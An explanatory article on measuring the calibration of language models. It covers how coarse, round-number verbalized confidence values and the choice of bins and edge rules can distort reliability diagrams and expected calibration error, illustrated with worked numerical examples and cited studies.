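# How coarse confidence outputs distort reliability diagrams and expected calibration error for language models

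## What reliability diagrams and expected calibration error measure

Calibration is the agreement between a language model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If only 60% are correct, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 95% are correct, it is underconfident. Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, and with expected calibration error (ECE), which summarizes the plot as a single number. For both, the evaluator must first sort the answers into groups, and the sorting rule matters a good deal when a model uses only a handful of different confidence values.

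Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where ŷ is the model's answer, y the correct answer and p̂ the model's confidence. In words: among answers with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p. The condition applies to groups of answers and never to a single one, since an answer given at 80% is either right or wrong and neither outcome contradicts the 80%. Nor does calibration amount to accuracy. A model that has a confidence of 0.7 in everything and answers correctly 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, although its scores give no hint as to which answers are the wrong ones.

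### Verbalized confidence and token scores

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a judgment of whether each answer is correct and a number for the model's confidence in it. For language models, that number can come from two different sources.

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being correct that a model states in its output text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) obtained it with a prompt that asks for a short best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might output "Guess: Canberra. Probability: 0.9", so its verbalized confidence is 0.9. The model generates those digits as text, just as it generates the city's name.

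A token score is a confidence score computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the prompt gives the same question with four options, (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth, and asks for the letter alone. If the model outputs "B" and gave that token a probability of 0.83, the token score is 0.83. The output text does not include this number, so the evaluator needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

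The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, evaluators often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.85 in this example.

Researchers sometimes describe a quantity as a model's own probability when it is not a token score in this sense. Many commercial models did not expose their token probabilities in 2023, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and estimated the probability of the most common answer from the samples. These estimates can only be multiples of 0.1. They found that verbalized confidence is often better calibrated than the same model's "conditional probabilities", which here are sampling frequencies, even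 though a figure caption in the paper refers to log probabilities.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's verbalized confidence can be well calibrated while its token scores are badly calibrated, or vice versa. They ask evaluators to state which signal they tested. Verbalized confidence is more relevant to users, who generally see only the text.

### A worked example with ten answers

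Suppose a model answers ten questions and the evaluator records a token score for each answer (the numbers here are invented). The six correct answers have scores of 0.39, 0.74, 0.77, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98, and the four wrong ones have scores of 0.31, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.94. Because no two scores are equal, the evaluator cannot reliably estimate how often the model is right at a score of exactly 0.74. Only one answer has that score, and it is correct, so the measured accuracy is 100%. Evaluators therefore group nearby scores. Zhu and colleagues, like many others, divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, and the ten answers here fall into three of them. The gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

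| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

The reliability diagram for these answers has three points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis: (0.35, 0.50), (0.75, 0.50) and (0.95, 0.75). A perfectly calibrated model would have all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal, such as the two on the right, indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The point on the left is based on two answers, but readers can't see that from the plot. Zhu and colleagues warn that a diagram without counts can misrepresent a model when some bins hold very few answers, so many published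 diagrams include a histogram of the scores underneath.

ECE turns the last column of the table into a single figure:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum is over the bins b, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of those answers that are correct, confidence_b is their mean score, and n is the total number of answers. For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.21. When the grouping matters, the name "binned ECE" makes clear that the figure comes from score bins.

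The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another. The model's mean confidence over all ten answers is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.60, a net overconfidence of 0.15, but the ECE is 0.21 because the underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total. Opposite errors within the same bin do cancel, so the evaluator's choice of bins determines which errors can offset each other.

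Definitions of ECE also vary between papers. Tian and colleagues describe it as an average "(squared)" error, and with squared gaps the same ten answers would score about 0.05. ECE values from two papers are directly comparable only if both used the same formula.

The table uses equal-width bins, which cover equal stretches of the score scale. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes the main alternative, equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of answers and so have equal weight in the sum, but have unequal widths. With five equal-mass bins of two answers each, the ECE of the example is 0.22. This is close to the equal-width result, but the difference can be much larger in other cases.

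A low ECE does not show that a model's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as the model with a constant 0.7 makes plain. Evaluators therefore often report two other measures beside it, neither of which needs bins:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. The example contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the correct answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Only the order of the scores matters: if every score fell by 0.1, the AUROC would stay the same while the calibration changed.
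- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the example comes to 0.26. It responds both to poor calibration and to scores that fail to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### One point for each issued forecast

Meteorologists drew reliability diagrams long before anyone applied them to neural networks, and their forecasts were easy to group. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) describes an experiment at its St. Louis office, where fourteen forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts between November 1972 and March 1973. The forecasters had to choose the probability of rain from thirteen values: zero, two small values,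 and 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.10.

Winkler and Murphy checked the forecasts by computing how often it had rained when a forecaster issued each probability on the list, then plotting that frequency against the probability. Because all forecasts in a group shared the same probability, they didn't have to choose bin edges or decide where on the horizontal axis to plot each point.

The resulting graph was easy to read. The curve for rain at a particular gauge ran slightly below the diagonal at low probabilities and slightly above it at high ones. The curve for rain anywhere in the metropolitan area ran clearly above the diagonal. The forecasters gave an average probability of 0.240, but rain fell somewhere in the area in 33.2% of the periods, a real error of judgment that regrouping the forecasts would not remove. But the list restricted what forecasters could express. As Winkler and Murphy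 note, two different forecasts above 0.10 had to be at least 0.10 apart, so a forecaster who thought rain slightly more likely at one gauge than at another often could not record the difference.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, assume that a forecaster chooses the probability of rain from a finite set of values. They describe the forecaster by two functions: how often the forecaster gives each value x, and how often it rains when the forecast is x. The forecaster is well calibrated if the frequency of rain equals x for every value x that the forecaster uses.

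A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated under this definition while using only a few distinct values. Suppose it rains on 23% of days and the nearest permitted values are 0.2 and 0.3. A forecaster who gives 0.2 on 70% of days and 0.3 on the rest is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days given 0.2 and 30% of the days given 0.3. A forecaster can also use many distinct values and be poorly calibrated.

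Meteorologists still plot one point per forecast value. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) attributes this to forecasters rounding their probabilities to a finite set. One rain diagram from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) covers twelve values between 0 and 100% and lists below the plot how often each value was issued.

### How bins came in, and why they stayed

Statistical models and machine-learning classifiers produce continuous scores. A neural network may give one image a probability of 0.8137 and the next 0.8141, and in a test set of thousands, few scores are identical. If answers were grouped by exact score, most groups would contain a single answer and have an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) write in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the diagram is "straightforward" when there are only a few distinct probabilities,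 but that continuous scores led researchers to use "binning and counting", which starts from a typically arbitrary number of bins.

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, list the ambiguity caused by different binning procedures among the "long noted" shortcomings of reliability diagrams, and cite a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler on the point. That paper, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, is better known for its favourable assessment of weather forecasters, who, according to its abstract, can formulate probabilities "in a reliable manner".

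Machine learning researchers adopted binning anyway, because no alternative was as simple. Zhu and colleagues credit ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini and others, and they take their choice of tools from a 2017 study of neural network calibration by Guo and others. Researchers came to choose the number of bins by convention. Zhu and colleagues use ten, citing earlier papers. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, a study of a contest to trace engineered DNA to its source, uses fifteen, following Guo and others. Some grouping is hard to avoid with continuous scores, and ten or fifteen bins are a defensible default.

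Evaluators of verbalized confidence are in the same position as Winkler and Murphy. A model that states its confidence in text tends to use a few round numbers, so its scores are coarse, meaning that they take only a few distinct values across a test set. Evaluators could again plot one point per value, but they have largely kept using bins. Tian and colleagues sorted verbalized probabilities into confidence bins to compute ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) present the binned formula as standard and treat verbalized estimates as suitable input for it, though they concede that researchers rarely justify their binning choices.

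Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, a sample they describe as illustrative rather than complete. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who each use their own prompt and bins.

Suppose, for example, that a model only states 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1.0. Winkler and Murphy would have plotted one point for each value. Ten equal-width bins instead merge the answers at 0.95 with those at 1.0, leave seven bins empty, and have edges exactly at 0.8 and 0.9.

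## Why language models state only a few confidence values

When evaluators ask language models for a probability or a percentage, the replies cluster on a few round numbers, most of them high. Researchers have reported this since 2023, for models from several developers and with several prompts. It happens partly because a model computes probabilities for many possible numbers but prints only one. However, those probabilities already favour round numbers, and the reason for that is less certain.

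### Early counts of stated values

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. For the four models whose confidence values they plotted on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, most values lay between 80% and 100%, and many were multiples of five. In the most extreme case in the paper, GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step before answering the same problems, and it gave 100% confidence to every answer.

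Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, published the counts themselves for Llama 2 Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They reused the prompt of Tian and colleagues. On the 1,221 multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the models stated these values:

| Stated value | 7B | 13B | 70B |
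|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 112 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 309 | 108 | 221 |
| 0.8 | 727 | 851 | 955 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 61 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 21 | 32 | 3 |

The largest model stated 0.7 or 0.8 for 96% of the questions. Every value was a multiple of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same three models on three other question sets, and 0.8 was the most common value in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Accuracy ranged from 22% for the smallest model on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, to 71% for the largest on a set of grade-school science questions. If the stated values had followed the models' chances of being right, the most common value should have changed too. The models did respond slightly to difficulty. The 70B model stated 0.8 for about half of the questions on TruthfulQA,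 compared with 78% on CommonsenseQA, mostly because it stated 0.7 more often.

### Six models on a scale from 0 to 100

Evaluators typically ask for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how six models use that scale. Two are commercial models, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind. The other four have open weights: Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, and Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B from Alibaba.

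Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The prompt asked for an answer and then for a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). It did not ask the model to explain or reason about its confidence. Dai and Wang set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0, so that the model always generated its most probable next token. They excluded responses that broke the required format. When they left out the request for a whole number in a pilot, only about 8% of responses contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90", so the instruction changed few responses.

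| Model | Most common value (share of reports) | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Entropy in bits | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 94.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 96.5% |
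| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 95.3% |

Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 permitted confidence values, and its three most common values made up at least 78.2% of its reports. Easy questions do not explain this concentration, because the models answered between 68% and 81% of the questions correctly. When a model reported its most common value, its accuracy was 10 to 29 percentage points below that value.

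The entropy column measures how evenly a model spreads its reports over the scale. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of reports at each value. A model that uses two values equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that used all 101 equally often would have 6.66 bits.

The printed entropies run from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, but some are too low for the shares printed beside them. Gemini's most common value has 68.4% of the reports, the next two have 23.7% between them, and the rest have 7.9%. Treating these three groups as single values gives an entropy of 1.16 bits, and splitting the second and third groups into their separate values can only raise it, so Gemini's printed entropy is too low. The printed entropies for both Qwen models are too low for the same reason. There is also a smaller mismatch for GPT-5.2, whose top three values have an average share of 85.3% in the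 main table but 83.5% when averaged from the figures for the three question sets (83.2%, 85.8% and 81.5%). The decimals are therefore not very reliable, but the general picture holds because even double the printed entropies would be far below 6.66 bits.

The table shows more than rounding. A model that rounded a well-spread confidence to the nearest five would regularly use 21 values, and each report would be within 2.5 points of the unrounded number, which an evaluator could tolerate. Models lose more information by concentrating their reports on two or three of the round numbers. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports cover only 12.4% of the scale, and Gemini's cover 6.9%. Llama 4 Maverick and Scout used more than 21 distinct values, so they must have stated some numbers that are not multiples of five, but too rarely to change the distribution much.

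These figures describe six models that their developers released before mid-2026. Later models may distribute their scores differently.

### From token probabilities to one printed number

After the answer and the word "Confidence:", the model assigns a probability to every number that could come next. A decoding rule picks one token, and the evaluator sees only that token. In the simplest case, a number such as 95 is a single token, but some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split it into 9 and 5. The model then generates the first digit before computing probabilities for the second.

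Suppose a model has just answered two questions and computes these probabilities for the number that comes next (the figures are invented):

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability of 90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Probability of 85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Probability of 80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the distribution | 92 | 90.25 |
| Number printed at temperature 0 | 95 | 95 |

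The second distribution leans lower than the first, but both lead to an output of 95 because that value has the highest probability in each. The two answers would look the same in a reliability diagram. The means of the distributions, 92 and 90.25, preserve the difference, although neither mean is guaranteed to be well calibrated.

Temperature changes how often the model prints each number. At temperature T, the chance of a token is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's original probability for that token. At temperature 1 these probabilities are unchanged, so the model would print 95 in 55% of runs on the first question and 45% on the second. At temperature 0.3 the figures would be about 87% and 67%, and they would approach 100% as the temperature fell to 0. The model would not print 92 at any temperature, because 92 has zero probability in both distributions.

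The token probabilities themselves must favour round numbers, because decoding alone would not produce them. If a model spread its probability smoothly around a best estimate, the peak would fall on 93 or 94 as readily as on 95. Dai and Wang have direct evidence of this preference in two of the open-weight models. On MMLU questions, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability assigned to the five most likely confidence tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B, although only 21 of the 101 permitted values are multiples of five.

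Dai and Wang do not explain how they treated numbers that consist of several tokens. If a model generates 95 digit by digit, the first token is 9, which could also begin 90 or 97, so it's unclear whether that token should count as a multiple of five.

Their temperature experiment provides a second source of evidence that does not depend on reading tokens. They reran GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. GPT-5.2's share of round reports (multiples of five) fell from 94.2% at temperature 0 to 91.4% at 0.3 and 88.1% at 1. Maverick's fell from 88.7% to 85.2% and 81.4%. Since sampling at temperature 1 follows the model's original probabilities, 88.1% is also an estimate of the probability GPT-5.2 puts on multiples of five. Maverick's 81.4% is 11 points below the 92.4% from the token analysis, perhaps because the less likely tokens outside the top five are less often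 round.

The exact size of these declines is uncertain because the two figures for temperature 0 match, to the decimal, the paper's averages over all three question sets, which would be unlikely if they came from MMLU alone. The figures for temperature 1 still clearly show that round numbers dominate when the model samples. The Llama 2 counts support this, since Zhang and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1.

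### Scales with unfamiliar endpoints

A model might state 90 and 95 so often because they are natural choices for high confidence on a scale that ends at 100. To test this, Dai and Wang changed the scale's endpoints, using ranges such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38, and kept the rest of the prompt. The lowest number still meant no confidence and the highest still meant absolute certainty. A model that converted its confidence to the range from 0 to 73 would express certainty as 73 and an even chance as 36 or 37.

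Multiples of five make up about a fifth of the whole numbers in every range tested, so a model with no tendency towards them would state one roughly a fifth of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the six models.

| Permitted range | Reports that were multiples of five | Reports outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 88.7% to 96.5% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| 0 to 97 | 85.3% to 93.8% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
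| 0 to 73 | 71.2% to 82.6% | 1.8% to 5.8% |
| 14 to 86 | 68.5% to 80.1% | 2.4% to 6.5% |
| 7 to 79 | 69.8% to 81.2% | 2.1% to 6.1% |
| 3 to 38 | 58.3% to 68.4% | 8.6% to 21.2% |

The models stated fewer round numbers when the range had irregular endpoints, but even on the narrowest range, the share of round numbers was about three times what an even spread would give.

Gemini adapted only partly to the new ranges. On the ordinary scale, it stated 100, meaning absolute certainty, in 68.4% of its reports. If it had rescaled these answers to the range from 0 to 73, they would have become 73. But 82.4% of its reports on that range were multiples of five, so at most 17.6% could have been 73. On the range from 0 to 97, 93.8% of its reports were multiples of five, so most of the answers that had been 100 must have moved to another multiple of five instead of 97.

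Reports outside the permitted range are a clearer failure to follow the prompt. On the range from 3 to 38, they made up 8.6% of GPT-5.2's reports and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's. Dai and Wang counted only numbers that missed the range by more than 5% of its width, so the true rates may be higher. On the range from 0 to 73, for example, they would count a report of 80 but not one of 75. One plausible cause is that the models kept using the familiar scale and stated numbers like 80 or 90, but the rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

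Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping the top at 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, a confidence that used to be 80 should become 92. If a model rescaled its reports this way, they would cover the same percentage of the new range as of the old one. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered 7.8% of the ordinary scale from 0 to 100 but only 3.1% of the scale from 60 to 100, which is little more than one point. The other five models' reports also bunched more tightly relative to the available range. With the bottom at 20, four of the six models used slightly more of the range than before.

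### Where the tendency towards round numbers comes from

Dai and Wang's preferred explanation is that models learn to predict text in which 90, 95 and 100 are common and 93 is rare, so they give the round numbers more probability regardless of the question. As evidence, Dai and Wang report that the probability on round-number tokens correlates strongly with the share of round numbers in the output (0.93 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.91 for Qwen3-235B).

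That correlation is weak evidence about training text. A model's output comes from its token probabilities, so the two would correlate wherever those probabilities came from. Dai and Wang did not count numbers in any training corpus, and outsiders can't easily do so for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, whose developers keep their training data private. The results on irregular ranges fit the explanation, but would also fit a model that has learned the 0 to 100 scale well and follows unusual instructions badly.

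Raw frequency also predicts the wrong round numbers. Small numbers such as 10 and 20 are far more common in ordinary text than 95, yet models rarely state them as a confidence. The frequency of 95 in passages where people say how sure they are could explain why models state it. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that models may be imitating the way people express confidence. They point out that the values they observed resemble patterns other researchers had found in the training text of GPT-like models. This explanation is more plausible than raw frequency, but a resemblance between two distributions doesn't establish that one caused the other.

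Some of the Llama 2 data suggests that number tokens are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues had the same models choose a phrase instead of a number, from a list with entries such as "Almost Certain", "About Even" and "Unlikely", and then converted the phrases to numbers. The list itself limited the number of distinct scores, but the 70B model chose phrases that converted to 0.9 for 1,172 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, a heavier concentration than its 955 numerical reports of 0.8. A general tendency to express high confidence could explain this, whereas the frequency of digits in training text cannot. That tendency would act together with rounding when the model has to state a number.

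The possible causes are hard to separate because they are related. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists number frequency, rounding conventions and the way tokenizers split numerals as reasons to experiment with scales. Round numbers are frequent in text partly because people round, often to signal that a figure is approximate. A model that has learned this convention might print "90%" to mean roughly 90%, as a person would. According to the same paper, matching percentages in the output do not, on their own, reveal the process that produced them.

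To test whether training data causes models to favor a few round numbers, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text in which, say, 93% is a common way to express confidence, and then check whether the models state 93% more often. Neither Dai and Wang nor Xiong and colleagues ran such an experiment. For now, the evidence that models put most of their probability on a few round numbers is much stronger than the evidence for any particular reason.

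The prompt also affects which confidence values a model states, so a fixed property of the training text cannot fully explain the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 20, the share of top-five token probability on multiples of five fell to 67.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and 69.8% for Qwen3-235B, although the models and their training data had not changed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verbalized scores can collapse near the top of the scale, and that carefully chosen examples in the prompt can prevent a complete collapse. Prompt wording can also raise the stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token scores.

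*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether verbalized confidence stays stable when the format changes. It used three prompt templates, including one for a whole number from 0 to 100 and one for a choice of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". Confidence counted as stable if the correlation between formats was at least 0.60. The paper concluded that verbalized confidence varies with the format and is not a stable property of the model. Counts from one prompt are therefore a poor guide to the scores that another prompt will produce. Dai and Wang advise evaluators to look at the distribution of scores before interpreting any calibration metric. That distribution needs to come from the evaluator's own prompt.

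## How bin boundaries and ties change the measured error

Binning coarse scores can make the ECE lower than it would be if computed separately at each score, because overconfidence at one score can cancel underconfidence at another in the same bin. The size of the drop depends on which scores share a bin. For round scores, this can depend on whether a boundary value such as 0.90 is assigned to the bin below or above it. Equal-mass bins have a different problem, because they can split answers with the same score across several bins.

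### Why merging groups can only lower ECE

The effect is easiest to see in counts of answers. Adding up the confidences in a group gives the number of correct answers that those confidences imply. For example, 200 answers at 0.85 imply 170 correct ones. If 190 are in fact correct, the implied number minus the actual number is −20. This difference, written E below, is the group's gap multiplied by its number of answers, so a positive E means overconfidence. For n answers in total,

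ECE = (|E₁| + |E₂| + … ) / n

This is the ordinary ECE formula, provided that the confidence of each group is the mean score of its answers.

Suppose the evaluator now merges two groups. The merged group has a difference of E₁ + E₂, and

|E₁ + E₂| ≤ |E₁| + |E₂|.

Merging two groups of predictions into one bin never raises ECE. If both groups are overconfident, or both underconfident, ECE stays the same. If one is overconfident and the other underconfident, ECE falls by twice the smaller of the two groups' contributions to it.

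Per-value ECE is the ECE with one group for each distinct score. Score bins merge some of those groups, and putting the whole test set into one group merges all of them, which leaves only the distance between mean confidence and overall accuracy. It follows that

|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ binned ECE ≤ per-value ECE.

All three are equal if no value is underconfident, or if no value is overconfident. The bins then make no difference.

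Binned ECE is guaranteed not to exceed per-value ECE only if answers with the same score share a bin and each bin's confidence is the mean of its scores. Equal-width bins always meet the first condition, but equal-mass bins may not. Some evaluators might use the bin's midpoint instead of the mean. A model that always states 0.90 and is right 90% of the time would then have a binned ECE of 0.05, because the midpoint of the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 is 0.95, even though its per-value ECE is 0.

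Going from ten equal-width bins to twenty splits each bin in half, which can raise ECE or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, as long as the rule for assigning values on bin edges stays the same. Going from ten to fifteen can move ECE in either direction, because some of the fifteen bins straddle the edges of the original ten. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests the confidence scores of a model called Laya and reports an average ECE that follows this pattern, rising from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.143 with ten, 0.149 with fifteen and 0.156 with twenty.

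Per-value ECE is the highest ECE possible with bins that keep tied scores together, but it isn't always the best estimate of a model's miscalibration. If a model states 0.65 only six times in a test, the accuracy of those six answers depends mostly on chance, and per-value ECE includes that random variation as error. The effect is small when the model uses only four or five values and each has hundreds of answers.

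### A model with four stated values

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states one of four confidence values each time (the numbers are invented):

| Stated value | Answers | Accuracy | Correct answers implied | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 200 | 95% | 170 | 190 | −20 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 80% | 270 | 240 | +30 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 85% | 380 | 340 | +40 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90 | +10 |
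| All | 1,000 | 86% | 920 | 860 | +60 |

The model is underconfident by 0.10 at its lowest value and overconfident by 0.10 at the other three. The per-value ECE is (20 + 30 + 40 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.10. The mean confidence is 0.92 and the accuracy is 0.86, so no set of equal-width bins can bring the ECE below 0.06.

With ten equal-width bins, the ECE depends on which edge each bin includes. If each bin includes its upper edge, 0.85 and 0.90 share the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and their differences of −20 and +30 sum to +10. The values 0.95 and 1.00 share the top bin, with a difference of +50, and the ECE is 0.06. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, 0.90 moves to the top bin. The difference at 0.85 is then no longer offset, and the ECE rises by two thirds to 0.10, although only one inequality sign in the code has changed.

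The miscalibration at 0.85 is real in this example, because 95% accuracy over 200 answers is too far from 85% to be chance. The figure of 0.06 is calculated correctly but hides this miscalibration. A reliability diagram using bins that include their upper edges would hide it too, with one point at a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.86. The model would look slightly overconfident there, although it is underconfident by 0.10 on two fifths of those answers and overconfident by 0.10 on the rest.

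The effect is not always this large. If the same model is right 87% of the time at every value, the differences become −4, +9, +32 and +13. The error at 0.85 is now so small that there is little to cancel:

| Grouping | Values that share a bin | ECE, original accuracies | ECE, 87% at every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | all four | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| 10 bins, upper edge included | 0.85 with 0.90; 0.95 with 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
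| 10 bins, lower edge included | 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.95 with 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| One group per value | none | 0.10 | 0.058 |

### Scores that fall exactly on an edge

Stated confidences such as 0.80 and 0.90 lie exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins, so the rule that assigns edge values to the upper or lower bin can affect many answers. In Dai and Wang's tests, more than a third of Llama 4 Maverick's answers had a stated confidence of 90%, and changing the rule moves all of them to the adjacent bin. The rule affects almost no answers when scores are continuous, because a token score of exactly 0.9 is unusual.

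Fifteen bins avoid part of the problem. Their edges are multiples of one fifteenth, so the only multiples of 0.05 that fall on an edge, apart from 0 and 1, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A stated 0.90 falls inside a bin, but 0.80 is still on an edge, which would matter a good deal for the Llama 2 models, whose most common value was 0.8. Twenty bins have an edge at every multiple of 0.05, but they still keep most round values apart because each bin contains only one multiple of 0.05, except for a bin at one end of the scale that contains two.

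Not every paper states which bin a boundary value belongs to. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ten bins that include their upper edges, and its first bin also includes 0. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also includes upper edges but makes no exception for 0, so its definition, taken literally, assigns an answer with a stated confidence of 0 to no bin. Such an answer would add nothing to the error even if it were correct, although it would still count in the total number of answers. This omission is harmless for models that rarely state 0.

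Even when an evaluator has chosen a rule for ties, some answers may go into the wrong bin because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A common way to compute the edges is to multiply 0.1 by each whole number from 0 to 10. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 7 × 0.1 gives 0.7000000000000001, slightly more than the stored value of 0.7. If bins include their lower edges, a stated confidence of 0.7 should go into the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, but it is just below the computed edge and goes into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. The same happens at 0.3 and 0.6. The computed edges at 0.8 and 0.9 equal the stored values, so answers with those confidences go into the intended bins.

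Another program might find the bin by multiplying the score by ten and dropping the fraction, which would put 0.7 in the upper bin, as intended. Two evaluators could therefore describe their bins identically but group the same answers differently. Rounding doesn't affect comparisons between whole numbers, so an evaluator who asked for confidence from 0 to 100 can avoid the discrepancy by binning the percentages before dividing by 100.

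### When every value is overconfident

Calibration errors can cancel only if they run in both directions, and those of strongly overconfident models may not. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the verbalized confidence of eight models on six sets of test questions covering mathematics, science, general reasoning and factual knowledge. They computed ECE twice, with ten equal-width bins and with ten equal-mass bins. The two values differ by less than 0.01 in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and question set.

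Equal-width and equal-mass bins give very similar ECEs where the errors are largest. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-14B answered 11.3% correctly and had an ECE of 0.760 with equal-width bins and 0.759 with equal-mass bins. A model that is rarely right but usually states high confidence is overconfident in nearly every bin, however the evaluator sets the boundaries.

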